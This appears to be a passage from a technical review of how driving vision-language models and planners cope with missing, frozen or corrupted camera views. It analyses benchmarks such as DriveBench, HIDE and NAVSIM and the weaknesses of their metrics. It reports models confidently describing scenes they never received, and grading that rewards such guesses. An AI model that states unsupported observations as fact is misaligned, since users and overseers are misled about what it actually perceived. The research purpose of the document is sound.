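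Models seem to recognise a complete lack of images more easily than a partial one. With no images, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that the full set of images would have supported. When it had some images but not enough, it answered 30.4% of the questions in the main test. The prompt explicitly allowed it to abstain, which may explain why it behaved differently from the models in *Mirage* that described absent images.

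DriveAnswer also asks whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. When the models had pictures from only a single moment, four of the five always chose an action rather than abstain. Nguyen and colleagues count this as answering without support. But a car can't abstain, and slowing down because the evidence is incomplete may be the right decision, so on questions like these the action a model chooses matters more than whether it abstains.

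## Answers about scenes the model cannot see

If a camera view is missing and its image tokens carry no information about the road, the model's answers about that side of the car depend on the rest of the input and on patterns learned in training.

### Where the content comes from

Sometimes the question supplies most of the answer. One DriveBench planning question asks what the car could do about an object tagged at a given point in the back-left image. Given only black images, Qwen2-VL 72B replied that the object was likely a pedestrian or something stationary near the car's path, and recommended slowing down or stopping. The tag in the question revealed an object at that point, and the model added the pedestrian. Xie and colleagues indicate that the object was a motorcycle.

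Models also draw on what streets usually contain. In another DriveBench example, simulated water covered the lenses, and four models had to list the important objects. Three listed traffic lights and two listed pedestrians, although Xie and colleagues report that neither is visible in the pictures. The reference answer includes a red light and a person on a bicycle, so the guesses were partly right.

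Unlike these sources, neighbouring views show this particular street at this moment. Only they and earlier images can justify a claim about what the dead camera would have shown.

### Inference and invention

Suppose the back-left camera has failed and the cab of a truck fills the left edge of the front-left picture. That picture ends at 90° from straight ahead and doesn't include the trailer, so the truck must extend into the area the failed camera would cover. Earlier images can also help locate a truck that has left the picture. If the car is passing the truck at a relative speed of 3 metres per second, the truck will be only 3 metres further back one second after its cab leaves the front-left picture, still too close for a lane change.

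This evidence supports the claim that there is a truck in roughly that place. It doesn't show that the truck is signalling or that another car is following it, though a model can invent such details in the same sentence.

The difference can be written as a rule for updating odds. For the cyclist of the earlier example, who is visible only to the back-left camera,

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(these images if the cyclist is there) / P(these images if not).

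The five remaining images look the same in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. For the truck, the fraction is very large because a cab cut off at the edge of the picture would be very unlikely if the rest of the truck weren't there.

If a cyclist is in the gap during one in 100 lane changes, a model that always reports a clear lane will be right 99 times out of 100, even with all six cameras covered. So a claim can be true without the model having any grounds for it. An invented empty road is also harder to spot than an invented object, because the reply names nothing a reader could look for.

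### DriveBench's no-image control

DriveBench included an early attempt to measure how much of a driving answer comes from sources other than the images. In results from January 2025, Xie and colleagues replaced every image with a black one and repeated the multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. The models are now old, but the pattern still helps interpret newer scores. The last two columns give the scores out of 100 that GPT-3.5 gave the same answers and their explanations.

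| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, black images | GPT-3.5 score, clean | GPT-3.5 score, black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 41.87 | 43.59 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 40.22 | 38.33 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 42.64 | 37.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.58 | 33.25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 32.98 | 4.20 |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.5% | 23.5% | 46.60 | 52.46 |
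| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 38.15 | 21.53 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 35.51 | 32.65 |

GPT-4o answered 118 of the 200 questions correctly with the pictures and 119 without them. Always choosing "going ahead" would have got 100 right. GPT-4o is unlikely to have beaten that by 19 without the pictures through luck, so it probably got useful hints from the camera names and coordinates. The similar totals don't prove that it ignored the pictures when it had them, since it may have got different questions right in the two runs.

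Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing. If they often declined to answer, the largest drops in score in the table would reflect the best behaviour.

That explanation fits Qwen2-VL 72B better than Phi-3. A correct option is worth 50 points, so Phi-3's 17.5% accuracy accounts for less than 9 of its 32.65 points with black images. To make up the rest, its explanations would have had to average about 24 points, compared with 8 when it had the pictures. More likely, the accuracy program missed some answers that GPT-3.5 accepted, or GPT-3.5 gave credit for wrong ones. InternVL2's scores show the same mismatch. LLaVA-NeXT scored lower than its accuracy implies, since 34.5% should have earned it at least 17 points.

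Whether a model answers without seeing the scene also depends on the type of question. Without images, Qwen2-VL 72B's score fell from 49.35 to 5.57 on open-ended questions about what would happen next, but only from 61.30 to 53.35 on planning questions. The model seems to have mostly stopped making predictions, but it continued to give driving advice.

### Common answers and lenient scoring

A model can score well without pictures partly because some answers are much more common than others. In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement are "going straight". If a model got 85% of these questions right with pictures and gave the most common answer without them, its score would fall by only about 6 points when all its cameras failed. It would fall by 35 points if the most common answer were right only half the time, as in DriveBench's rebalanced motion questions.

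Training on unbalanced data makes this worse, because a model can reduce its errors by learning the most common answer instead of learning to interpret the picture. Xie and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on DriveLM tend to memorise the most common answer and give it even when the pictures contain no evidence. They found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most answers are "stop" or "going ahead".

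Rebalancing doesn't help with open-ended answers, whose scores depend on the model that grades them. GPT-3.5 compares each reply with a reference answer, and sometimes a description of the object, but it doesn't see the images. For the motorcycle question, the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the real image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping, which scored 43 points. With black images, it recommended slowing down or stopping and scored 77. Of the 40 points for the correct action, GPT-3.5 gave the first reply 10 and the second 30, though neither agrees with the reference.

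The scoring rules for lists of important objects are a poor fit for the task. They award points for the predicted action, the predicted motion, relevance to the driving context, awareness of the situation, clarity and grammar. None explicitly deducts points for naming an object that isn't there. In one example under Frame Lost, Xie and colleagues note that GPT-4o named visible objects, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM named some that the available pictures didn't show. GPT-4o scored 60, LLaVA-NeXT scored 58 because it lost two points for grammar, and DriveLM scored 40. The three models received the same scores in the water example, which uses a different scene.

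GPT-3.5 grades more strictly when given more context. It gave one GPT-4o reply 86 points when it had only the scoring rules, the reference and the reply. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the object lowered it to 60.

In *DriveRX*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several models' scores for 300 driving answers with human scores. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's scores are therefore informative on average but a weak basis for judging small differences, especially when the question is whether a model invented something.

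### Later scores under Camera Crash and Frame Lost

Diao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter driving model, DriveRX, and tested it on DriveBench alongside newer open models. The following table gives the scores on the multiple-choice questions about how a tagged object is moving. GPT-3.5 again graded the answers out of 100.

| Model | Clean | Camera Crash | Frame Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
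| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.40 | 32.93 | 31.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.75 | 26.50 | 19.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.68 | 28.21 | 19.38 |
| InternVL3 78B | 47.33 | 32.09 | 24.53 |
| DriveRX | 42.79 | 33.68 | 26.74 |

LLaVA-1.5's flat score is the most worrying result in the table, even though it makes the model look the most robust. Each of these questions concerns an object in one camera's view, so a model that uses the image should lose accuracy when that image goes black. LLaVA-1.5's row is identical to the one in DriveBench, so Diao and colleagues apparently copied it. In DriveBench, the model's accuracy was exactly 50.0% with clean images, black images and all 15 corruptions, because it always answered "going ahead", whatever the images showed.

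The fall in Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score suggests that the picture did affect its answers. If GPT-3.5 followed its scoring rules, at most 38% of the answers under Frame Lost were correct, fewer than always answering "going ahead" would get. But the fall doesn't show that the model handled the missing frames safely, because a model loses the 50 points for the correct option whether it declines to answer or invents a turning car.

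The scores under faults also seem to come from very few questions. DriveRX's scores for all 15 corruptions are consistent with averages over 34 replies, whereas DriveBench has 200 questions of this kind. With so few replies, chance could shift a score by 8 points or more. DriveRX's 9-point loss under Camera Crash is therefore uncertain, though its 16-point loss under Frame Lost is probably real.

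On planning questions, DriveRX scored 78.63 with clean images, 75.96 under Camera Crash and 78.18 under Frame Lost. In DriveBench's own results, GPT-4o's planning score rose from 75.75 to 84.08 under Camera Crash. General advice to keep a steady speed and watch the surroundings suits most scenes, which also helps explain models' high planning scores on MVDriveBench with only the front view.

The open-ended questions about important objects should be more sensitive, because they cover the whole scene. Yet DriveRX's score rose from 22.97 with clean images to 26.10 under Camera Crash and 26.81 under Frame Lost. The scores under faults are consistent with averages over only 21 replies, so the rise may be chance. Still, a model that lists only what it can see should score lower under these faults, and DriveRX did not. Invented objects could also easily go undetected under the scoring rules.

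DriveRX's training might encourage guessing. Diao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to favour replies that scored highly with a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B. That model had no access to the pictures, so a lucky guess could score as high as a correct observation. They didn't test whether this made DriveRX guess more often.

### Absent images and blank videos outside driving

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. They distinguish it from the usual hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail when describing a real input. A failed camera on a six-camera car falls between the two cases, since the model receives five real images and may answer as if it had also received the sixth.

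In the test described earlier, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Some of the invented details were very specific. When asked about images it had not been given, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. For a missing image of a newspaper, it gave the language as Spanish in one configuration and Chinese in another.

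Such disagreement could help expose invented answers, because a model that reads a real number plate should give the same answer every time. It would be less useful for common driving answers such as "going ahead", which a model could guess 20 times in a row with no picture.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model detects a missing image. The consumer apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through programming interfaces, but much of this difference disappeared when the message began with "Number of attachments: 1". A driving prompt that introduces six camera images similarly implies that all six are present, and its wording stays the same after a camera fails.

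Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Part of this is chance, since a model that normally scores 75% on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model that answers confidently without an image either relies on the text alone or builds a false picture in its internal activations and answers from that. They compared replies to reworded versions of the same question, labelling a reply as a mirage if it stayed nearly the same without the image. A simple classifier could use the difference in activations to separate mirages from other replies with 96–97% accuracy on radiology questions, which contain few hints, and 71–76% on medical exam questions, which contain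 more. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and haven't yet tested whether these activations cause the answers. If the hypothesis also holds for driving, removing camera tags from the questions would prevent only the guesses that come from the text.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, ran a test that more closely resembles a dead camera. They replaced every frame of cooking videos with black and asked models and people which step came first, which came last or in what order the steps occurred. The correct response was to report that the video was blank, which people did every time. GPT-5-nano did so in 56.3% of cases, LLaVA-NeXT-Video in 18.1%, three Qwen2.5-VL models in 14–16%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%.

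Gemini 2.5 Pro was nevertheless the best of these models on real videos with the steps rearranged, scoring 69.1%, while GPT-5-nano scored 24.5%. Evidently, a model that interprets videos well may still not report that one is missing. When the models answered wrongly on the blank, rearranged and unrelated videos, they gave the most plausible-sounding answer 56–70% of the time, depending on the model.

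Sethuraman and colleagues then measured how much Qwen2.5-VL 7B's next-token probabilities changed when a blank video replaced a real one. The difference (KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) was 4.27 with neutral questions, but only 0.48 when the question listed the cooking steps in their usual order. A question that suggests its own answer can therefore leave the video with little effect on the model's predictions. Driving questions that name an object and its position may have a similar effect, though none of these experiments used driving scenes.

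### What a direct test would need

To measure how much a driving model invents about a view it cannot see, researchers would withhold one camera's image from the model but keep it for scoring. They would ask an open question about the whole scene, such as which road users are near the car and where, without tags that reveal what the withheld image shows. They would then collect every claim in each reply about the part of the road that only that camera covers, including claims that it is empty.

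Each claim then needs two checks. One group of annotators would compare it with the withheld image. Another group, seeing only the model's inputs, would judge whether the remaining views or earlier images support it.

| | True in the withheld image | False in the withheld image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the model's inputs | Correct inference | Reasonable mistake |
| Not supported | Lucky guess | Invention exposed by the image |

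Both entries in the bottom row count as invention if the model states the claim as fact. Checking claims only against the withheld image would miss lucky guesses, including most claims that an empty-looking lane is clear. The 3D boxes in nuScenes could speed up the comparison for vehicles and pedestrians, but people would have to check claims about objects without boxes, such as traffic lights and fire hydrants.

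The test should also include a run with all six images, because models describe non-existent objects even when every camera works. Only the increase in these descriptions after the failure would be due to the missing view. Researchers could also test whether a model is inferring an object from the remaining images by removing the image that supports the inference. If a model reports the truck because its cab is in the front-left picture, it should stop reporting the truck when that picture is also removed.

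None of the main driving benchmarks has tested what models claim to see in a missing camera view. DriveBench comes closest with its Frame Lost examples, but it doesn't report how often models named objects in the black images. Nguyen and colleagues measure whether a model abstains when evidence is missing, not what it claims about the withheld view. Javadov and colleagues restored the withheld cameras, but their models chose from fixed options and never had to describe the missing views.

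## Planned trajectories when part of the view is lost

A model that answers questions can answer that the left lane isn't visible, but a planned path has no way to include that answer. If a VLA plans a move to the left while the back-left camera is dead, the path is safe only if the lane happens to be empty, whatever the model would have answered about it. A planner can still respond to the missing view by slowing down, staying in its lane or stopping, so evidence that it has responded has to come from changes in the path.

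### Displacement error and collision rate

Displacement error is the usual name for the distance score in an open-loop test. For a plan with *T* positions,

displacement error = (1/*T*) × Σ ‖planned position at time *t* − driven position at time *t*‖.

The collision rate is the share of plans in which the car's outline, moved along the planned path, overlaps another road user's recorded position at the same moment.

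Displacement error counts a metre too far forward the same as a metre too far back, though only the first risks hitting the car in front. It also penalises a planner for stopping when a camera fails, because the human driver could see the road and kept going. The collision rate measures safety more directly, but in most recorded moments nothing is in the way, so even a poor plan rarely hits anything.

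### How the car's own motion keeps the error low

A planner can predict the three seconds of a nuScenes plan fairly accurately by extending the car's current motion. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and slows by 0.25 metres per second each second. A planner that ignores the cameras and assumes the car will continue straight at its current speed is off by 0.13 m after one second, 0.50 m after two and 1.13 m after three, or 0.58 m on average. Published planners with six working cameras have errors of about this size.

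If the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, the same blind planner is off by 7 m on average. But if such braking makes up 2% of the recordings, it adds only 0.14 m to the overall score.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that ego status, data on the car's own motion such as its speed, dominates open-loop scores on nuScenes. The paper gives the dataset's imbalance as one reason. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *GWMDriveVLA* that, as a result, planners that use cameras barely get worse on this test when the images are blank.

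The shortcut is less accurate over longer periods. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) used another dataset and assumed that each car continued straight at its recorded speed for 6.4 seconds. The average error was 6.32 m, compared with 2.00 m for Alpamayo R1, a VLA that used the cameras.

### A conventional planner with one view or none

BridgeAD is a planner without a language model. It detects the road users around the car, predicts their movements and plans a three-second path. It receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, and keeps a memory of its last three frames, but it doesn't take ego status as an input. This blocks the easiest form of the shortcut. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Past and Future*, tested it on nuScenes with some or all of its views missing:

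| Images | Average displacement error | Average collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six views | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front view only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| Blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

The large error with blank images shows that BridgeAD depends on its cameras. It seems to depend mostly on the front one, since losing the other five adds only 9 cm. The collision rate more than doubles, from 0.09% to 0.22%, but across the 6,019 moments in the validation recordings, that is only an increase from roughly 5 plans to 13. The paper doesn't specify whether the five missing views were black or absent.

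The bottom row gives a reason to be cautious about the collision rate. A planner with no images and no reading of its own speed still avoids a collision in more than 98% of its plans. But in a simulator that recreates dangerous situations, the same planner crashed in 76.2% of runs with all its cameras working.

Planners with similar displacement errors can also differ greatly in safety. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a simpler planner, BEVPlanner, had an error of 0.57 m, slightly lower than BridgeAD's, but its collision rate of 0.73% was about eight times as high as BridgeAD's. Neither planner used ego status.

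### Covering the hazard or another part of the picture

A better test would concentrate on moments when something is in the car's way. Guo and Song (2026) built such a test, HIDE, in *Hidden Hazards*. They started with 5,043 nuScenes keyframes and kept those with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist that was within 35 m of the car, almost straight ahead, and close to the path the human driver took over the next five seconds. This left 691 scenes from 80 drives. The nearest hazard is a car in 429 of them and a pedestrian in 170, at a median distance of 18.8 m.

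HIDE covers part of the front camera's image with simulated glare or a dark, blurred disc that imitates dirt on the lens. In one version, the glare or disc is centred on the hazard. In the other, it is equally strong and at the same height in the image, but near the left or right edge, so the hazard stays visible. HIDE also includes fog, rain and the overexposure of a tunnel exit, which affect the whole image.

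The main planner is AutoVLA, a VLA with about three billion parameters. It receives four frames, half a second apart, from each of the front, front-left and front-right cameras. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and a command that matches what the human driver did. It plans five seconds ahead. AutoVLA doesn't receive the rear or back-left views, so it would have no image of the cyclist in the earlier example even if every camera were working.

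The table compares each condition with the same scenes without damage. It leaves out three of the 691 scenes because AutoVLA didn't complete a plan for them in at least one condition.

| Front picture | Collision rate | Scenes that newly collide | Scenes that no longer collide | Change in distance planned | Displacement error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 16.1% | – | – | – | 1.10 m |
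| Clean, run again | 16.0% | 2 | 3 | +0.05 m | 1.11 m |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% | 39 | 6 | +0.64 m | 1.18 m |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 | −0.03 m | 1.13 m |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% | 34 | 8 | +0.07 m | 1.15 m |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 | 23 | +0.15 m | 1.12 m |

Dirt over the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.8 points, while dirt elsewhere raised it by 0.7 points, an increase that could be chance. So the extra collisions happen mainly because the dirt hides the hazard, and much less because it lowers overall image quality. Displacement error rose by only 8 cm, so it would hardly have revealed this.

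A standard three-second test would also have missed the danger. AutoVLA's collision rate within three seconds was 0.6% on clean images and rose by only 0.4 percentage points, or about three scenes, when dirt covered the hazard. The danger appears later in the plan, after the path has continued for several seconds towards the hidden hazard.

Guo and Song's conclusion that damage away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged is too strong. Dirt away from the hazard changed the outcome in 33 scenes, compared with 5 when they reran the clean images. The plans got better about as often as they got worse.

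The two positions are also not perfectly matched. By the published formula, more than a tenth of a disc this size falls outside the picture when it is placed near the side. Dirt over the hazard also usually covers the middle of the road, which is probably the most useful part of the picture for any plan. Covering the same spot in scenes with an empty road would show how much losing that part of the view changes the path on its own.

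### Plans that start moving too soon

A planner that detects the loss of the view ahead should slow down. In 39 scenes, AutoVLA's plan led to a collision only when dirt covered the hazard. In 92.3% of these scenes, the plan made with dirt travelled farther than the plan made from the clean view, by 5.4 m on average.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a clean plan stops short of a car and the new plan hits it, the new plan will nearly always be longer. The corresponding share was 88.9% for the tunnel exit and 76.7% for rain, although neither raised the collision rate by more than 0.4 points. The average planned distance over all scenes avoids this problem. AutoVLA planned 0.66 m farther with dirt over the hazard than with dirt elsewhere, a difference very unlikely to be chance. With moderate glare, however, the collision rate rose without any clear difference in average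 distance.

AutoVLA's plans also collided often on clean images, and about 92 of these 111 collisions came when the car was standing still or nearly so. That was the case in 247 of the 688 scenes, and 37.2% of the clean plans in those scenes collided, compared with 4.3% when the car was moving. Guo and Song attribute the high rate on clean images to AutoVLA extending its current speed until it reaches a car that the human driver stopped behind. But a stationary car that kept its current speed would have stayed where it was, so AutoVLA must have planned to set off too soon. The command to keep going forward, which it received in most scenes, may have encouraged this.

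The same applies to about 20 of the net 33 collisions added by dirt over the hazard. In a typical case, then, the car is probably waiting in traffic and the planner moves it forward once the vehicle in front disappears from the image. The collision rate also rose in scenes where the nearest hazard was a pedestrian, from 5.3% to about 11%.

### A planner that slows down

Guo and Song ran HIDE on two more VLAs. Qwen-Drive receives the same three cameras and four frames as AutoVLA, while Impromptu-VLA receives only the current front-camera image and a text description of the car's recent motion. Each cell in the last three columns gives the change in collision rate, in percentage points, followed by the change in planned distance.

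| Planner | Scenes | Length of plan | Collision rate, clean | Dirt over the hazard | Dirt elsewhere | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 688 | 5 s | 16.1% | +4.8, +0.64 m | +0.7, −0.03 m | +4.1, +0.07 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 668 | 5 s | 2.4% | +0.6, −1.10 m | −0.1, +0.02 m | +8.7, +0.23 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 134 | 3 s | 0.0% | 0.0, +0.62 m | 0.0, +0.42 m | 0.0, +0.63 m |

Qwen-Drive slowed down when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate hardly changed. The slowdown could reflect caution about the gap in the view, but a dark disc in the middle of the road could also look like an obstacle. Severe glare over the hazard also shortened its plans, by 0.59 m. Because a bright patch looks much less like an object, this makes caution somewhat more plausible.

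The caution wasn't reliable, though. In fog, Qwen-Drive's plans became slightly longer and its collision rate rose by 8.7 points, more than AutoVLA's did under any condition. Moderate glare away from the hazard also raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 points, even though the hazard was still visible.

On 1,004 real night scenes, Qwen-Drive still planned paths 0.51 m shorter when dirt covered the hazard than when the dirt was elsewhere, but it didn't slow down enough, and its collision rate was 9.0 points higher. AutoVLA's plans at night were 2.75 m longer with the hazard covered, and its collision rate was 4.4 points higher.

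Impromptu-VLA's collision zeros are weak evidence of its safety because its plans end after three seconds, before most of the other planners' collisions occur. Its plans became longer with dirt in either position, and the increase was slightly larger when the dirt covered the hazard.

HIDE doesn't show what these planners would do if the whole front camera went black. The hazard would be hidden just as completely, since the front-left and front-right views cover only the edges of the front view. But a black image is a much clearer sign of a fault than a dirty patch, and the planners might respond to it with more caution or with none.

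### One bad frame out of four

HIDE also varied how long the damage lasted. For AutoVLA, Guo and Song placed severe glare over the hazard either in all four front frames or only in the latest one, leaving the frames from 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds earlier clean.

| Severe glare over the hazard | Collision rate | Scenes that newly collide | Scenes that no longer collide | Change in distance planned | Plans passing within 2 m of the hazard |
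| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.1% | – | – | – | 10.9% |
| Latest frame only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 | +0.87 m | 14.4% |
| All four frames | 20.9% | 44 | 11 | +0.85 m | 18.5% |

With three clean frames left, the collision rate was almost back to normal, so AutoVLA evidently gets useful information from its older frames. If a camera loses a single frame, the planner may still have enough information from half a second earlier to avoid a car or pedestrian.

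The other columns show that the single bad frame still lengthened the plans as much as four bad frames did, and in 53 scenes it changed whether the car collided. More plans also passed close to the hazard. The clean history seems to have prevented the worst outcomes but not to have kept the plan steady.

These scenes also make it easier to plan from old pictures. The car's median speed was 1.9 metres per second, so it moved only about a metre between frames, and most of the hazards it hit on clean images were stationary cars. At 15 metres per second, the car would have moved 7.5 metres since the latest clean picture, which might not show a pedestrian stepping into the road.

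How much this helps with a real dropout depends on how many frames are missing. Under the Frame Lost fault described earlier, each keyframe goes missing independently with probability *p*. The chance that all four front frames in AutoVLA's input are missing is therefore *p*⁴, or 1.2% at the easy level, 19.8% at the moderate level and 48.2% at the hard level. HIDE tested only one bad frame and four, so it's unclear whether AutoVLA would cope with two or three. Glare also leaves most of the picture usable, unlike a black frame. A planner such as Impromptu-VLA, which receives only the current picture, has no earlier frame to use.

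### Gray pictures in place of every camera

GWMDriveVLA applies a common test to ten families of driving VLAs. Its nine corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow, affect every camera a model uses, and none removes an individual camera or frame. Fu and colleagues also ran a control that replaced every image with uniform gray. Some of the planners use only the front camera, so for them this amounts to losing their only view.

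The main test is NAVSIM, which scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each term normally lies between 0 and 1. Because the collision and road terms multiply everything else, a plan that causes a crash or leaves the road scores zero, however close it is to the human driver's path.

DriveBase+, a planner that Fu and colleagues built with a single front camera, scored 91.27 with clean pictures and 52.97 with gray ones. With gray pictures it still had the car's motion data and the navigation command, which were evidently enough for more than half of its clean score. The 38-point loss contrasts with the small losses on nuScenes. In a related test, retraining a smaller planner without the car's motion data lowered its score by only 0.63 points. The benefit of the ego-motion shortcut therefore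 depends heavily on the test, and the shortcut appears to help much less on NAVSIM.

A small loss isn't always a good sign, as the results for a planner called NoRD show. When it had been trained only to imitate human drivers, it lost 18.6 points with gray pictures, less than half as much as AutoVLA, and very little under several of the milder corruptions. But its clean score was only 76.57, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it resisted the corruptions partly because it ignored the camera. Further training by reinforcement learning raised its clean score to 85.80, but also raised its loss with gray pictures to about 36 points. Its score with gray pictures therefore fell from 58 to about 49.

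GWMDriveVLA also includes two VLAs that use all six nuScenes cameras, OpenDriveVLA and UniDriveVLA. Blacking out one of their cameras at a time would directly test what a side or rear view contributes to a plan, but the published tests don't include this.

### Missing plans and prompt errors in RoboDriveBench

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboDriveBench, a benchmark with 5,689 nuScenes frames and six image corruptions, none of which removes a camera or a frame. A further condition, called "transmission corruption", deletes words from the prompt rather than frames. Deleting these words raised the displacement error of the camera-only version of the paper's planner from 0.43 m to 1.92 m, far more than any of the image corruptions did.

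Displacement error and collision rate again diverged in the image results. Motion blur less than doubled the displacement error of UniAD, a planner without a language model, from 0.66 m to 1.18 m, but raised its collision rate ninefold, from 0.13% to 1.18%. The team's version of OpenEMMA, a VLM planner that receives one front picture and five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, barely changed under any image corruption. Its error was 0.95 m on clean images and between 1.08 and 1.10 m on corrupted ones. A planner that relies mostly on its motion history would produce this pattern.

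RoboDriveBench also addresses a problem that any test of missing cameras will face. A VLM that writes its path as text may return something that isn't a path, including a refusal to plan. Ordinary scores leave such replies out, so a planner that fails on the hardest scenes can look better for it. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty:

penalised error = (error with corruption / clean error) × (1 + invalid plans / all plans).

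The penalty for unusable output is mild. A planner that returned nothing usable in half of the scenes and was unaffected in the rest would score 150%, the same as one whose error rose by half. The penalty is also the same for a garbled reply and a justified refusal, although a car could respond to a clear refusal by handing control to a simpler emergency system.

### Whether stated reasons change with the path

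Alpamayo R1 outputs a path of 64 positions and a short reason for its plan, such as slowing for the vehicle ahead. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested it on 1,996 scenes with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. They applied each disturbance to all the cameras at once and did not test a missing camera or frame.

The wording of the reason changed in 5,443 of 15,968 cases, about a third. In those cases, the path differed from the clean path by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the wording stayed the same.

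By the published formula, each of these distances is the norm of the difference between two whole paths, so it grows with the number of positions. Dividing by 8, the square root of the 64 positions, gives a typical gap of about 2.7 m per position when the reason changed and 0.5 m when it didn't. The displacement errors support this interpretation, since the average error rose only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m under the worst noise. The ratio is still about five to one, but the paper's comparison of a 5 m deviation to crossing several lanes doesn't hold if 5 m means about 0.6 m per position.

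Some of the changed reasons would matter greatly on the road. In one example, the model first planned to keep its distance because of the vehicle ahead, but with noisy pictures it planned to stay in its lane because nothing needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found no added doubt in such replies. The model described the lane as clear as confidently with damaged pictures as with clean ones, much like the models that described images they had never received.

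Changes in the reason and the path are correlated, but damaged pictures could alter both without the new reason causing the new path. The two also do not always change together. Darkened pictures changed 39% of the reasons but added only 0.05 m to the displacement error.

A change in the model's reason could still serve as an alarm. Under the mildest noise, this check caught 78.7% of the paths that deviated by more than 5 m on the paper's measure, with false alarms in 4.1% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3%, with false alarms in 27.1%. But the check compares each reason with the one the model gives for clean pictures of the same moment, and a car with a failed camera has no such pictures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons from one moment to the next instead, but they have not yet tested this. It might catch a sudden blackout, but if a camera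 froze, the model could keep giving the same reason long after the road had changed.

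## Frozen and dropped frames while driving in simulation

In a closed-loop test, a camera fault can affect later plans as well as the current one, because each plan determines where the car takes its next pictures. A small error can lead to an unfamiliar view, such as a lane seen at an odd angle, and the planner may respond with a bigger error.

Average error can understate how badly a model drives. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a driving model completed all three of its runs in normal conditions but had a collision in all three runs in the "sun" condition. Its average distance from the intended line less than doubled, from 1.18 to 2.08.

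### How a freeze differs from a delay

A planner constantly makes small steering corrections and relies on new camera frames to end each one at the right time. Suppose the front camera freezes when the car is 30 cm left of the lane's centre, travelling at 10 metres per second. The planner steers gently to the right, along a curve with a radius of 200 metres. After one second the car has moved 25 cm to the right and should straighten up, but the picture still shows it 30 cm left of centre, so the planner keeps steering right. After three seconds the car has moved 2.25 m and is partly in the next lane.

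A freeze also misplaces everything else on the road:

position error = relative speed × time since the freeze.

When a car is driving at 10 metres per second, a one-second freeze misplaces a stationary object by 10 m and an oncoming car at the same speed by 20 m. A car ahead moving at the same speed stays where the picture shows it. If the planner knows its own speed and how old the picture is, it can correct the whole error for the stationary object but only half the error for the oncoming car, because the other 10 m comes from that car's own motion.

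With a constant delay, the picture stays out of date by the same amount, so the error stops growing. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary truck at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The planner brakes when the truck appears 15 metres away. If the pictures are one second late, the truck is only 5 metres away by then, and the car hits it at about 7 metres per second. If the camera instead froze when the truck was 25 metres away, the truck never appears closer, so the planner doesn't brake and the car hits the truck at full speed 2.5 seconds after the freeze.

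### Detecting a frozen frame

A system can detect a frozen picture only by using information from outside the picture, and the most direct evidence is the time of capture. If the camera adds the timestamp, a repeated picture carries an old one, but if the computer adds it on arrival, the repeated picture gets a new timestamp and passes a check for old ones. Clocks can also fail, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) lists faulty clock synchronisation among the reasons data from different sensors stop matching in time.

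A program can also detect a freeze by comparing pixels. Sensor noise slightly changes the pixel values even when the car is stopped at a red light and nothing in the scene moves, so two identical pictures suggest a freeze. This works best on the raw pictures, because shrinking or compressing them removes some of the noise.

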